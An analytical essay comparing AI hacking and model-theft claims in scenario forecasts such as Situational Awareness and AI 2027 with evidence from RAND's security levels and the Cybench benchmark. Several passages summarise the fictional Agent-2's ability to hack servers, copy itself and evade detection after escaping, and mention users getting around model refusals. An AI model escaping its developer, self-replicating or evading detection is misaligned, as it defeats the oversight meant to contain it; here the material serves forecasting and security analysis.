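# AI hacking and model theft in AGI scenario forecasts, compared with events

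## What a scenario forecast is and how its cyber claims can be checked

A scenario forecast is a dated story of how artificial intelligence (AI) might develop. Its writers present it as one plausible path and don't attach a probability to every step. Several of these stories were widely read in the mid-2020s, including Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) and *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025). Their main subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can do. Their claims about computer security concern when AI will hack better than people and when a rival state, usually China, will steal a leading American model.

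Daniel Kokotajlo, later a researcher at OpenAI, had set out the method in *What 2026 looks like* (2021). He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took the first as given, and continued year by year to 2026. He expected the real world to diverge from his account quickly. The *AI 2027* team worked the same way until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Their story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, its Chinese rival, DeepCent, and OpenBrain's successive models, Agent-1 to Agent-4. In the story, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027.

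The more detail a scenario includes, the less likely it is to be right in full. Eli Lifland, one of the team, explained in AXRP's episode *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, knowing that vaguer statements are more likely to be true. If a story makes ten specific claims, and each has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole story has an 11 percent chance. It's therefore more useful to ask how fast the main trends ran compared with the story, and whether events happened for the reasons it gives, than to ask whether the scenario "came true". Kokotajlo proposed a stricter test in 2021, which was that anyone who holds the errors against him should produce a story of their own from the same year that is equally detailed and more accurate. That seems a fair way to judge a forecaster, but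 it doesn't much help people who made plans around the dates.

### The mode and the median

The 2027 in the title is a mode, the single year the authors thought most likely. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event has a 50 percent chance of happening. When the story came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) by AI Futures Project, the group behind the story.

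An invented forecast shows how the two numbers come apart:

| Year the event happens | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 or earlier | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 14% | 40% |
| 2029 | 11% | 51% |
| 2030 | 9% | 60% |
| 2031–2035 (4% a year) | 20% | 80% |
| After 2035, or never | 20% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, since no other year gets as much as 18 percent. The median is 2029, when the running total first passes 50 percent. Someone who believed this table could name 2027 as the most likely year and still be 74 percent confident that the event would come later.

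The long tail of late outcomes pulls the median later than the mode. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) points out that a hardware breakthrough can speed things up, but a war or firm regulation can slow them down by much more. A story built by picking the most plausible next step each time leaves out such surprises and runs too smoothly. The piece also notes that AGI forecasts on two public forecasting sites, Metaculus and Manifold, had a peak around the end of 2027 and a median in 2031. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the story for a general audience, suggested that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than about four outcomes in five. He added that the team had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and because it would be annoying to change.

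Rare events are also hard to place in a scenario. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3 percent chance each month. In any given month it probably won't happen, so a writer who always picks the likeliest outcome never includes it. Yet the chance of at least one such event in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63 percent. This matters a lot for the cyber claims because the theft of a leading model looks like an event of this sort. The writers had to leave the theft out or choose a month for it, so the month is much less informative than their underlying claim that China will steal a model once models speed up AI research enough to be worth the risk. If February 2027 passes without a theft, that should count only a little against them, though several years without one, while American companies held models as useful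 as Agent-2, would count heavily.

MIRI's piece predicted in April 2025 that people would look back on the scenario and call it too fast. The AI Futures Project complains that the *Guardian* and others compared the old mode with the output of a newer model run on median settings, and those newspapers were wrong to do so. But the distinction between mode and median could be used to excuse any miss. The scenario describes its forecast through 2026 as "substantially more grounded" than the rest, because it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For 2027, it says events could plausibly run about five times slower or faster. The mode and the median can't be very far apart over the short period to the end of 2026, so it is reasonable to hold the scenario to its dates for that period.

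### Weights, secrets and zero-days

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, stored in a file. Someone who copies the file can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND, notes that training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief would still need the model's architecture, which is easier to steal than the weights, and computing power to run the model, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The file is terabytes in size, which gives defenders a chance to notice the theft while it is being transferred.

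Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods a company uses to train its models, and they take up far less data than the models' weights. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, compares 1 kilobyte of stolen secrets a month with 2 terabytes of stolen weights. Dean calls this a difference of about a million times, but those figures differ by a factor of two billion. About 1,000 employees at a leading company have broad access to such secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory, so a competitor can obtain them by hiring one of those employees.

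A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Nevo and colleagues distinguish an attacker who finds one zero-day from an attacker with a steady supply. For attacks on an ordinary technology company, the experts they consulted gave a top criminal group a 60 to 80 percent chance of finding and using a single zero-day, but only a 20 to 40 percent chance of having a steady supply. They gave a standard operation by a leading state a 60 to 80 percent chance of having a steady supply. AI that finds flaws cheaply would presumably matter most by giving smaller groups the steady supply that only states have had.

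### Four claims and the evidence for each

Readers often confuse four claims: that a model can hack, that someone uses it to hack, that someone steals its weights, and that one state gains a lasting advantage in cyberwar. Each needs different evidence, and different people have access to that evidence.

Claims about whether a model can hack are the easiest to check, because anyone with access can give it a target and see if it gets in. But few people may have access to the most capable models. In *AI 2027*, only the team that built Agent-2, OpenBrain's leadership and security staff, a few dozen US officials and many Chinese spies know what it can do. Public test results therefore show only the minimum ability that exists, and the best unreleased model may be well above it. Tests of ability also don't show what a model intends to do. OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 could hack into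 servers, install copies of itself and evade detection, but can't tell from this whether it would try.

Confirming that someone has used a model to hack requires an actual incident, with traces on the victim's machines and, ideally, matching prompts in an AI company's records. The company sees the prompts and decides how much to publish. Victims see the intrusion but may be unable to tell whether a person or a model typed the commands. If the attackers run a model on their own hardware, no AI company has records of the attack. Public counts of AI-run attacks will therefore lean towards those that went through a commercial service whose owner was monitoring its use.

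Theft of weights is even harder to check, because the owner keeps the original. SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024 that a skilled intruder could copy the file without altering it, and that nobody might ever know. Good evidence of theft would be network logs showing the transfer, an indictment, or the same weights on someone else's servers. Nevo and colleagues count at least one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta's language model appeared publicly online, but a spy agency would have good reason to keep its copy secret. Many national security experts told the RAND team that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The absence of any reported theft is therefore only weak evidence that none took place. The scenario's authors think algorithmic secrets are much easier to steal than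 weights and that their theft is much harder to detect, so the absence of reports is even weaker evidence for those.

In the story, the company notices the theft when a monitoring program built on Agent-1 flags an unusual transfer. Company leaders tell the White House, and the officials who need to know find out quickly. The thieves get in with an insider's administrator credentials. A state could steal a model this way without any AI, which limits the theft's value as evidence of AI hacking.

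The claim of a lasting advantage needs the most evidence. Officials in *AI 2027* see a critical advantage in Agent-2 because thousands of copies can search for weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. Confirming such an advantage in the real world would require seeing one side's operations succeed repeatedly while the other side failed to catch up, despite having time to patch its systems and train its own models. Only the intelligence agencies of the states involved could see most of this, and each would see its own side better. High scores on hacking tests can't confirm a lasting advantage. In the story, the United States has the better model, but when it attacks DeepCent in retaliation for the theft, it does no serious immediate damage because China has already cut the relevant computers off from outside networks.

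### RAND's attackers and security levels

A forecast that describes a company as open to theft needs to specify which attackers could succeed. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts and sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC), each with a matching security level (SL). A company at SL3, for instance, can probably stop attackers in the third class and below.

| Class and level | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget up to |
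|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | Amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2, SL2 | Professional hackers seizing an opportunity | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3, SL3 | Crime syndicates; also insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4, SL4 | State-backed groups on standard operations | 100, in varied professions | A year | $10 million |
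| OC5, SL5 | The most capable states on top priorities | 1,000, years ahead of public expertise | Years | $1 billion |

Budgets rise tenfold from the first class to the second and from the third to the fourth, but a hundredfold from the second to the third and from the fourth to the fifth. Insiders are in the third class even though they may have little money or hacking skill, because a disgruntled senior researcher already has access that outsiders would spend months trying to get. The leading cyber nations can each run more than 100 fourth-class operations a year.

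RAND also defines its highest security level, SL5, more tentatively than SL4. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most attacks in the corresponding class, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues judged it infeasible to protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and thought the necessary measures might take about five years. Their experts agreed fairly well about what criminals can do but much less about what states can do, which matters because every theft in these forecasts depends on state capabilities. Nevo and colleagues also warn that deciding which real systems meet a given level is difficult and even controversial. A statement that a company "is at SL3" is therefore an estimate, usually made by someone who has not seen the company's defences.

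### Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) provides a more exact measure of hacking ability. It collects 40 problems from four professional-level "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams race to break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve a secret string, the flag. The problems cover cryptography, web security, reverse engineering, forensics, exploitation of software flaws, and miscellaneous topics.

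One of these problems gives the solver the source code of a website protected by a password and a one-time code. The login file contains the username and password, which are both "admin". The program that checks the one-time code compares values too loosely, so the solver can get the flag by sending a true-or-false value instead of the code. An AI model works on a problem like this by running commands on a Linux machine, reading the output, and trying again. It scores 1 if it finds the flag and 0 otherwise, though the benchmark can also split a problem into smaller questions for partial credit.

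Cybench is useful for forecasting because it measures each problem's difficulty in human time. A problem's "first solve time" is how long the fastest human team in the competition took to solve it, and these times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues tested eight models, and without hints none solved a problem that had taken the fastest team longer than 11 minutes. That result is long out of date, but it gave forecasters a starting point.

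A Cybench score is an unreliable measure of real hacking. Zhang and colleagues believe well-chosen problems can stand in for it, but they acknowledge that a competition problem usually tests one skill, while a real attack may chain several flaws together. The solver of a competition problem also knows that a way in exists. The problems date from 2022 to 2024, so models of the time were less likely to have seen the answers in training, but newer models may have. Dean allows for some of this by treating the problems as much easier than the average real hacking task and converting scores into a "hacking horizon". This is the length of job, measured by how long a team of five top professionals would take, at which an AI succeeds half the time. Cyber ranges are simulated networks on which a model has to carry out an attack in many steps. They resemble real hacking more closely, although many have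 nobody defending the network.

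## Lab security and AI espionage in the forecasts of 2021 to 2024

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* contains nothing about AI hacking, espionage or the theft of models. The dangers he wrote about in 2021 were propaganda and censorship, and he described the rivalry between the United States and China as a fight over chips. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the story with him year by year, and neither of them mentioned hacking or theft. Astral Codex Ten introduced *AI 2027* by pointing out how accurate the 2021 story had been. Its good record is on chatbots, agents and chips, so it gives no reason to trust or distrust his later dates for cyber events.

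Three years later Leopold Aschenbrenner put espionage near the centre of his forecast. He published the 165-page *Situational Awareness* on June 4, 2024, after working on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. OpenAI had fired him that April. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, reports his account that he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document and the company treated this as a leak. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay. So he had seen one leading AI company, or "lab", from the inside, but he had also fallen out with it and had a financial interest in people believing his AGI date.

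### The argument of "Lock Down the Labs"

Aschenbrenner estimates that the computing power used for training grows by half an order of magnitude (factor of ten) a year and that better algorithms add the same again. Together they make a factor of ten a year, or 10,000 over four years. He also counts "unhobbling", his word for gains like turning a chatbot into an agent that works on its own. In the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, he thinks models went from roughly a preschooler's ability to that of a bright high-school student. Another jump of that size would bring AGI by 2027, which he called "strikingly plausible" in the abstract for a talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024). In his security chapter he also writes of three to four years, meaning mid-2027 to mid-2028.

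He writes in *Situational Awareness* that in 2024 the labs compared their security with that of other start-ups, not with that of defence projects. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers. Staff stored material on easily hacked online services and talked about their work at San Francisco parties. He had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed practically everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs.

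Aschenbrenner thought the algorithmic secrets were in danger well before the weights. GPT-4's weights wouldn't help China much, because better models would soon replace GPT-4, whereas a training method stays useful for every later model. He estimated that three years of algorithmic progress are worth about a 30-fold increase in computing power, or roughly threefold per year. He also guessed that American export controls on Nvidia chips raised Chinese labs' computing costs about threefold, so a leak of one year's methods would roughly cancel the effect of the controls.

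He also expected the labs' secrets from 2024 to be unusually important. Labs were running short of internet text to train on, a limit he calls the "data wall", and were trying to get past it with methods such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and synthetic data (computer-generated training material). A rival without the new methods would be stuck however many chips it had. Rivals could read about such advances until about 2022, but the leading labs had since stopped publishing them.

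This reasoning leads him to predict that "in the next 12-24 months, we will leak key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party. Counted from publication, the 12 months ended in June 2025 and the 24 months in June 2026. He repeats the window several times with varying confidence. In one place he says only that without better security the United States "may well" supply China with the breakthroughs. In a later chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he uses the same window as a deadline for locking down the labs. He therefore meant it partly as a warning that would help prevent the leak. But he also wrote that the labs were not on track to improve, so it seems fair to judge him on the unqualified prediction.

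Weights would need the strongest protection only once AGI was close, but Aschenbrenner expected the preparations to take many years because they would require new hardware, differently designed computer clusters and repeated testing. If they took about five years, as RAND estimated, an effort starting in June 2024 would finish in mid-2029, a year or two after his date for AGI. In the meantime, the United States would have to choose between building AGI that China could copy and waiting while its lead shrank.

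He most feared the theft of an AI that could do AI research by itself, just before an "intelligence explosion" in which such systems rapidly build better ones. China could use the stolen copy to start its own explosion, even if it had been far behind. *AI 2027* includes a milder version of this event, the theft of Agent-2, and specifies the month.

Aschenbrenner thought the practices of secretive hedge funds would do much to prevent ordinary commercial spying. To withstand China's full effort, he wanted data centres, including those that run finished models, cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases. Researchers would work under constant monitoring in rooms built for classified material, and several people would have to approve any code before it ran. An unnamed security expert told him that even after a private crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights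 if it made them its top priority. Only something like a government project would bring the chance below 10 percent. Aschenbrenner expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, but by his own dates the secrets would leak before then.

He also addressed the objection that these security measures would slow American research. A lab that gives up 10 percent of its speed for security falls behind its American competitors, he argued, so no lab wants to go first. But if every lab accepts the same slowdown, the country keeps an advantage that grows at 90 percent of the old speed, which is better than having a rival steal all of it.

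### What superintelligence would do in cyber conflict

None of the thefts Aschenbrenner describes would require AI, since bribed employees, recruiters and conventional hackers could carry them all out. He discusses AI hacking elsewhere in the essay, mostly as an ability of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than any person. In *From AGI to Superintelligence* he expects AI to be able to do an AI researcher's job by the end of 2027, and superintelligence to follow in 2028. In a slower version of this forecast, where human bottlenecks last longer, superintelligence arrives in 2028 or 2029.

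| Event in Aschenbrenner's forecast | His date |
|---|---|
| Key algorithmic secrets reach China | Within 12 to 24 months of June 2024 |
| AI can do the work of AI researchers | By the end of 2027 |
| Weights need protection from the most capable states | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |
| Some form of government AGI project | 2027 or 2028 |
| Superintelligence, including superhuman hacking | 2028, or 2028–29 in the slower version |

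He thinks superhuman hacking could cripple much of an adversary's military force. A lead of a few months might be enough, since an intelligence explosion could take AI from human level to far beyond it in that time. Whoever had the first superintelligences might be able to shut down the armed forces of countries without them, even before using the systems widely. He also writes that superintelligences could hack any "undefended" military, election or television system.

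The word "undefended" leaves out the difficult cases. Aschenbrenner doesn't explain how the attack would work, or what would happen if the other side disconnected its most important systems first. He relies on the 1991 Gulf War to show the value of a technological lead. The American-led coalition, with equipment 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. That is good evidence about guided weapons and better sensors, but I don't think it helps much to predict how quickly software could disable a military network.

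These chapters also give no date for an intermediate stage, in which AI hacks better than the best human hackers but is far from superintelligent. A reader in 2024 could have concluded from them that the cyber consequences would arrive nearly all at once, around 2028.

### Evidence, analogy and the AGI date

The best evidence about lab security in 2024 comes from Google DeepMind. It had published a framework with security levels from 0 to 4, roughly matched to RAND's scale, and put itself at level 0. Aschenbrenner thought a lab would need level 3 to keep out North Korea and level 4 to have even a chance against the most capable states. Companies don't usually understate their own defences, and he thought DeepMind, with Google's infrastructure, was perhaps the most secure lab.

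Aschenbrenner also cites the American indictment of a Google employee named Ding. According to the indictment, Ding pasted source files into the Notes application on a company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Google didn't notice at the time. Aschenbrenner says Ding got caught only after he did other careless things, such as promptly starting prominent companies in China. The case shows that one insider with no special hacking skill could take files from a well-defended company. It's weaker evidence for the loss Aschenbrenner predicts, because Ding took AI code and apparently chip designs, and nothing in Aschenbrenner's account suggests that the code contained a breakthrough in training methods.

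The stories about parties and job offers are plausible from someone who had worked at OpenAI, but nobody else can check them. Aschenbrenner also quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was already downloading all American AI research and code every night. If that were true, Chinese labs should have been close behind American ones. Yet Aschenbrenner ranks their models with those of second-tier American labs at best, and says that one of the better ones, Yi-Large, reached GPT-4's class more than a year after GPT-4. A shortage of chips could explain part of the lag. Apart from that, either Andreessen was wrong or stolen methods are worth less than Aschenbrenner thinks.

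Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) cites real cases to show what states can do. Spies have infiltrated a nuclear weapons programme that had no connection to outside networks, and hackers stole 22 million security clearance files from the American government. The second case is awkward for his argument that the government should guard the AI labs, and he admits that its security record isn't perfect.

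So he had good reason to say that China could steal from the labs. His prediction that it would do so within two years also depended on China wanting the secrets badly enough. He thought its leaders probably hadn't yet grasped the importance of AGI and weren't making their most extreme efforts, but that ordinary commercial espionage would be enough. That may well be right, but it's a judgement about intentions, and he doesn't give a confirmed case of China stealing a major training method from an American lab.

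Aschenbrenner uses the atomic bomb to illustrate the value of secrecy. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Leo Szilard begged him not to publish. Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed. In early 1941 Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, measured graphite's neutron absorption incorrectly and concluded that it was too high. The Germans had no published result to check this against and chose heavy water instead, a mistake that Aschenbrenner thinks ultimately doomed their project.

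"Situational Awareness" (2024) supports its case for lab secrecy with Fermi's decision to withhold his graphite measurement. His silence mattered only because Bothe, in Heidelberg, had measured graphite incorrectly; it would have made no difference if Bothe had got it right. Fermi could also withhold the result more or less on his own, whereas thousands of people had access to the AI labs' secrets. Trading firms seem a closer comparison. Several people told Aschenbrenner that they could give away their firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation, yet these firms keep their secrets. He thinks AI labs could do the same, since only dozens of people need the details of any given breakthrough.

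The case for a crash programme to protect weights depends almost entirely on when AGI arrives. If it arrives in 2035 and the programme takes five years, work could start as late as 2030. The case for guarding algorithmic secrets depends less on the date, since a useful method is worth stealing whenever AGI arrives. But calling the methods of 2024 to 2026 "key AGI breakthroughs" assumes that AGI will come from them. If AGI needs ideas that nobody has until the 2030s, China could have stolen everything between 2024 and 2026 and still not have had the key parts.

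### Kannegieter's objections

Two months after the essay appeared, Kannegieter (2024) disputed its forecast date in *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article for the security and law site Lawfare. He wrote that Aschenbrenner's forecast needed several "leaps of faith", including the comparison of GPT-4 with a high-school student, who can't write a grocery list in iambic pentameter but can generally be trusted not to invent court cases for a legal brief. Kannegieter also denied that language models could reason. He cited a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43 percent and people averaged 84 percent, and arithmetic tests in which GPT-4's accuracy was below 10 percent for numbers of five or more digits.

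Kannegieter had two further doubts about progress. The first was that good public training data might run out around 2028, a problem Aschenbrenner seemed to trust researchers to get round. The second was that no one knew how to stop models from making things up, which would ruin the work of an AI researcher that built each result on the last. Kannegieter preferred the forecast from a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance of automating work like their own by 2060.

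Kannegieter worried about what governments might do if they believed in a decisive race ending in 2027. They could use that belief to justify nationalising labs, shutting out foreign researchers or banning some large models, and he recalled what the red scares and the domino theory had led the United States to do in the Cold War. A later date would leave time for safety research and for building trust between countries. None of this addresses what Aschenbrenner wrote about security at the labs.

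Aschenbrenner could reply that security has to be ready in case the early date is right. Even if the chance of AGI by 2028 is only one in five, a programme that takes years must begin before anyone knows, and avoiding a one-in-five chance of handing a rival the most powerful technology in the world is worth a good deal of money. I find this convincing for background checks, access controls and better monitoring, which would be sensible for any company with secrets this valuable. The two disagree most about drastic measures such as moving all research into classified rooms. I find the argument much less convincing there, because the drawbacks Kannegieter describes are large and a ten-year error in the date would mean bearing them for a decade.

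Kannegieter's technical objections now look weaker, since models have overcome most of the failures he listed. Kokotajlo told Collier that in 2025 companies made agents by training them on purpose-built problems in mathematics, coding and web research. This is reinforcement learning, one of the ways Aschenbrenner had named to get past the data wall. Its use supports the part of his prediction about labs developing important new methods during the window, but doesn't show that those methods leaked. A later scorecard, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds his date-specific claims more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

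### Why a leak of secrets is hard to confirm or refute

Kannegieter admitted that he had no inside information from the labs, and asked any lab with a hidden breakthrough to publish it so that others could test it. Aschenbrenner could hardly agree, since publishing the breakthrough would give it to China, but keeping it secret means that outsiders debating theft can't see what might be stolen.

They also have trouble saying what counts as a leak. Suppose an engineer leaves an American lab for a Chinese one and remembers which one of 50 experiments worked. The engineer may copy no files and may not think of this as stealing, but the new employer can skip the other 49. Rumours are a similar case. Aschenbrenner mentions many articles and stories circulating in San Francisco that claimed to describe the labs' advances in detail. A Chinese team that read them all would still have to run experiments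 to find out which were true.

The quality of Chinese models is an obvious but ambiguous sign of theft. A Chinese lab that catches up might have stolen the method, hired someone who knew it, worked it out from published hints or discovered it independently. A lab that stays behind might have every secret but too few chips. Aschenbrenner rejects the claim that stolen recipes are useless without practical experience, because he thinks Chinese teams already know how to run large training projects and could be told the missing recipe in a one-hour call. But teams that good might also find the recipe themselves, so their success would be poor evidence of theft. He would presumably answer that Chinese labs hadn't produced any of the key breakthroughs of recent years.

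Copying is easier to spot when both models can be inspected. Aschenbrenner notes that the Chinese model Yi-34B had essentially the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2, with a few lines of code changed, and people could see this because Meta had released its model. To detect copying of unpublished methods, someone would need to compare the two companies' private code and find the same arbitrary choices or mistakes. Prosecutors might be able to do that with a seized laptop, or an intelligence service with a source inside the Chinese company.

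The prediction's wording also makes it hard to judge, because nobody can be sure which breakthroughs were key to AGI until someone has built it. A confirmed theft between June 2024 and June 2026 would support Aschenbrenner, but a critic could say that the stolen method was a minor one. If no theft came to light, Aschenbrenner could say that one had gone undetected.

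## April 2025: how AI 2027 dated AI hacking superiority

*AI 2027* came out ten months after Aschenbrenner's essay and dated the stage he had passed over, in which AI hacks about as well as the best people and then better than any of them. In the story, this happens during 2027. Dean's supplement gives the numbers behind the dates. The numbers up to the end of 2026 come from a trend in test scores, and the later ones come from a forecast of how much AI will speed up AI research. A reader who doubts that forecast has little reason to accept the hacking dates for 2027.

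### From Agent-1 to Agent-4

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain wants a model that speeds up AI research. It trains Agent-1 heavily on coding, partly because a computer can check automatically whether a program works. As a side effect, this training has made Agent-1 a good hacker by late 2025. OpenBrain assures the government that the model will refuse malicious requests, and releases it to the public in early 2026. A footnote puts Agent-1's expected hacking level at 85 percent on Cybench. *AI 2027* equates that with a top professional team's performance on hacking tasks that take such a team four hours.

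Coding skill plausibly carries over to hacking, because someone who can read unfamiliar code, work out why it fails and write a small program to test a guess already has many of the skills needed to find a security flaw. If so, a company can't prevent a strong coding model from being able to hack just by leaving hacking out of its training. It can only train the model to refuse, and someone may find a way around the refusals.

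In AI 2027, the safety team finds in January 2027 that Agent-2 could hack into servers and copy itself if it had somehow escaped from the company. The team doesn't know how well it would do over the following weeks. Dean gives much lower odds of the model escaping in the first place.

A month later OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council and the Department of Defense. The model is "only" a little worse than the best human hackers, but the company can run thousands of copies at once. AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, and China steals the model soon afterwards. The American advantage at this point is the number of copies. That helps a lot with work that divides up easily, such as searching thousands of programs for flaws, but much less with a long, quiet intrusion into one network, where each step depends on the last and one clumsy move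 can alert the defenders.

By August 2027, officials are asking whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". In September, Agent-4 has "superhuman hacking ability", and OpenBrain puts it in charge of the company's cybersecurity. The story doesn't say in which month AI passes the best human hackers, but it must be between February and September. Aschenbrenner had expected superhuman hacking in 2028 at the earliest.

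In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), Scott Alexander, speaking only for himself, expected AI to scare people with hacking before it did so with bioterrorism. His reasons were that AI was improving especially fast at coding, hacking needed no laboratory supplies, and there were more hackers than would-be terrorists. He thought that once AI mastered cyberwarfare, governments would come under intense pressure to step in. They would restrict models that anyone can download, unless developers could guarantee that nobody could train them to hack. Campaigners for a pause would lose ground, because no one would want to let China's automated hackers get ahead. But some sort of regulation might already exist by the time AI could produce bioweapons.

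This claim is about alarm, since the abilities arrive together in the story. Agent-1 can give terrorists substantial help designing bioweapons in late 2025, but the scare comes only in July 2027, when outside evaluators test a cheaper version of Agent-3. By then officials have been thinking about cyberwarfare for five months. Alexander's points about supplies and numbers are good reasons to expect more hacking incidents than biological ones, but weaker reasons to expect more fear, because companies and governments already live with constant hacking and might tolerate much more.

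### The Cybench curve

Dean estimates that OpenBrain's best internal model would solve 16 of Cybench's 40 problems (40 percent) at the end of 2024, 32 (80 percent) at the end of 2025 and all 40 at the end of 2026. These scores follow a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens near the maximum. Scores on many other AI tests have followed similar curves.

On a logistic curve, the odds of success grow by the same factor each year. A 40 percent success rate is odds of 2 to 3, and 80 percent is 4 to 1, which is six times higher. Another sixfold rise gives 24 to 1, or 96 percent, which is about 38 problems out of 40. A logistic curve never reaches 100 percent, so Dean's last figure is rounded up.

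The scores also come with conditions. The model may submit up to ten answers to each problem, and learns each time whether the answer was right. Its computing budget is capped at what humans would be paid for the same job. If the job would take five professionals five hours at an assumed $200 an hour, the AI can spend $5,000. A government that wanted to get into a particular network would pay far more than that, so the forecast may understate what a state could do with the same model.

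The starting figure of 40 percent was an estimate that no public test had confirmed. The best single-attempt score that Zhang and colleagues obtained without hints in 2024 was 17.5 percent, with a limit of 15 steps per problem. They cite a joint test by the American and British AI safety institutes that allowed 100 steps and reached an average of 26.5 percent. Ten attempts and a better, unreleased model could plausibly account for the remaining gap to 40 percent. The exact starting figure doesn't matter much, because if the curve began at 26.5 percent and the odds still rose sixfold a year, every later score would arrive about four months late.

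This part of the forecast held up well. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* puts the best score at 82 percent in November 2025, and Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos became the first model to complete every task. But once models can finish a test, it cannot measure how much further they could go, and most of the story's hacking takes place after that point.

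### From a 25-hour problem to a 5-hour horizon

To go beyond the test's range, Dean converts scores in two steps into a hacking horizon, which is how long five top professionals would need for a job that an AI succeeds at half the time.

Competition problems are better specified than real jobs, in which a team may have only a vague goal. Dean therefore treats a success rate of nearly 100 percent on competition problems of a given length as equal to 50 percent on real jobs. He then divides the length by five, because competition organisers choose problems that have a solution, whereas he assumes a team doing real hacking would typically have to try about five approaches, each taking equally long, before one worked. The hardest Cybench problem took the fastest team about 25 hours, so a model that solves every Cybench problem has a horizon of 5 hours. The four hours in the story's footnote about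 Agent-1, divided by five, become 48 minutes, close to the 50 minutes Dean gives for the end of 2025.

The number five is a guess, and it isn't clear that dividing by it is right. If a real job needs five approaches at five hours each, the professionals spend 25 hours on it, so it is a 25-hour job by Dean's own definition. It is a 5-hour job only if you count just the time spent on the approach that works. There is still a good case for some discount, because a model that has practised on problems with a guaranteed way in may give up or keep repeating itself when there may not be one. But that argument is about how AI fails, and it doesn't produce a factor of five.

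The 25-hour figure is even less reliable. The solve times listed by Zhang and colleagues show that the fastest teams finished half of the 40 problems within 51 minutes and all but one within eight hours. The exception was Robust CBC, a 2022 cryptography problem whose solution includes a trick for extending a coded message without knowing the secret key. The next hardest took 7 hours and 34 minutes. Without Robust CBC, a perfect score would have given a horizon of an hour and a half by the same method, so including this one problem more than triples the figure for the end of 2026.

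Solve times are also rough measures of how long the work takes. For most problems, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the release time from the time of the first correct answer, so the result includes any hours the first team to solve it spent asleep or on other problems. For the one-time-code problem, they also had to guess the release time. The organisers announced the first solutions 4 hours and 52 minutes into the competition, and Zhang and colleagues assumed the problem had been released at the four-hour mark, which gives a solve time of 52 minutes. But the times understate how long most strong teams would have needed, because each comes from the fastest of many teams, from more than 500 in the smallest competition to about 4,500 in the largest. An AI that matches the fastest team's time is therefore better than the horizon suggests.

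All this changes the forecast for 2026 by some months. Dean forecasts that the horizon will grow sixfold that year, so a fivefold error would move the date of any milestone by nearly 11 months.

### Counting hackers

A horizon of 400 hours doesn't mean much to most people, so Dean also gives "top-hacker-equivalents", the size of the team that the AI could replace on jobs of a fixed length. The forecast for OpenBrain's best internal model looks like this:

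| Date | Cybench score | AI research multiplier | Hacking horizon | Top hackers replaced, 8-hour job | Top hackers replaced, 200-hour job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 40% | 1.05 | 10 minutes | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| December 2025 | 80% | 1.3 | 50 minutes | 1 | Under 1 |
| December 2026 | 100% | 2 | 5 hours | 3 | Under 1 |
| April 2027 | – | 5 | 24 hours | 15 | Under 1 |
| August 2027 | – | 25 | 400 hours | 250 | 10 |
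| December 2027 | – | 1,000 | 200,000 hours | 100,000 | 6,000 |

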